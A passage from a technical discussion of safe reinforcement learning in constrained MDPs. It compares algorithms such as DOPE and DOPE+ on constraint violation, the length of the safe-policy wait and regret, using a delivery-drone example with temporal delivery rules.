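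Liu and colleagues also consider an agent that isn't given a safe policy but knows that one exists and what its expected cost is. For this case, a second algorithm keeps the total violation below a constant, however long training lasts. This total is the plain sum, the weaker of the two measures of violation.

### The wait before exploration begins

At the start, the estimates are so uncertain that no policy may pass the pessimistic cost check, and DOPE has to use the safe policy instead. Bura and colleagues prove that the number of such episodes is at most of the order

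S² A H⁴ / m².

For the delivery drone, with 154 product states, nine actions, 62 steps and a margin of 0.2, the formula gives about 8 × 10¹³ episodes. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it far exceeds the 400,000 episodes in the 2021 experiment. The 2021 algorithm can allow free actions from the first episode because its designer supplies a slip bound. Without that bound, the drone has to follow the safe policy while it gathers the evidence.

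The wait would be shorter if the proof used the delivery rule. DOPE allows a cost of up to 1 in every step, so an error in the transition probabilities can change the expected cost by as much as H, but a missed delivery adds a cost of 1 only once. Replacing H by 1 in that part of the penalty would reduce the wait by a factor of H², to about 2 × 10¹⁰ episodes. Most of the remaining wait comes from treating each product state and time step as a separate unknown. The drone's chance of flying east from a given cell doesn't depend on the time or on whether it has its parcel, so the designer could pool all the observations from that cell.

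A better bound for large K doesn't guarantee an earlier start either. The penalty in DOPE+ includes the term 10⁴H²S² divided by the number of visits. For the delivery drone, 10⁴H²S² is about 9 × 10¹¹ before multiplying by a squared logarithm, so the penalty would stay above the whole risk allowance until the drone had visited a state trillions of times.

In small experiments, DOPE did much better than its bound. Bura and colleagues tested it on a circle of three states with six-step episodes and a media buffer with ten-step episodes, averaging 20 runs. The safe policy's expected cost was one fifth of the limit. Neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP violated the constraint in any episode, but OptPess-LP used the safe policy for so long that it lost far more reward than DOPE. OptCMDP learned fastest in the media task but violated the constraint while learning.

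A less conservative safe policy also led to slightly less regret, although the theorem gives it a larger bound because its margin m is smaller. This is likely because it earns more reward during the opening episodes. The safest available policy is therefore not necessarily the best one to start from.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* goes further and limits how often the agent needs its safe policy. The number of episodes that use this policy grows only logarithmically with the length of training, so their share of all episodes shrinks towards zero.

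### Which results apply to temporal rules

The finite-horizon results apply directly if the agent learns on the time-product MDP and, as before, a failed delivery counts as 1 and the limit is 1 − p. The algorithms of Liu and colleagues, Bura and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues would then, with high probability, keep the probability of failure within the limit in every episode.

However, they require every episode to start from the same state or the same distribution of states. The drone in the 2021 experiment starts each episode wherever it last stopped, so it would first have to fly back to base. The designer also needs to know the fallback policy's failure probability, although Liu and colleagues show how to relax this requirement for their algorithm.

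Yu and colleagues prove that DOPE+ is nearly optimal in its dependence on H when the margin m is proportional to H, which can happen if every step has its own cost. This result doesn't apply after the conversion, because a failed delivery has a total cost of 1 and the margin can therefore never exceed 1 − p. At p = 0.9, m is at most 0.1, so the factor 1/m is at least 10 however long the episode is.

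The discounted upper bounds of Vaswani and colleagues also apply if the state includes the clock and the designer scores success only at the deadline. Discounting then multiplies every success by the same factor, and the designer can multiply p by that factor to match. Their lower bound doesn't automatically apply, because the hard examples in its proof needn't be product MDPs of a bounded rule. But a choice between two routes can itself be a one-step temporal rule, so some growth with 1/ζ² remains.

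For linear MDPs, the designer can make a separate copy of the features for each automaton state. The enlarged model is still linear because the next automaton state depends only on the current one and the label of the next location. An automaton with five states makes the feature list five times as long.

Constraints on individual steps and constraints on the long-run average both give weaker protection. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* separates the regret caused by random variation in the returns of safe policies from the regret caused by ruling out unsafe actions, so it accounts for the reward lost to safety more precisely than a single worst-case formula does. But its limits apply to individual steps, so risk can build up over an episode, as it does with stepwise shields. Under a limit on the long-run average, the drone could miss every delivery in its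 first thousand episodes and still bring its average failure rate below 1 − p later.
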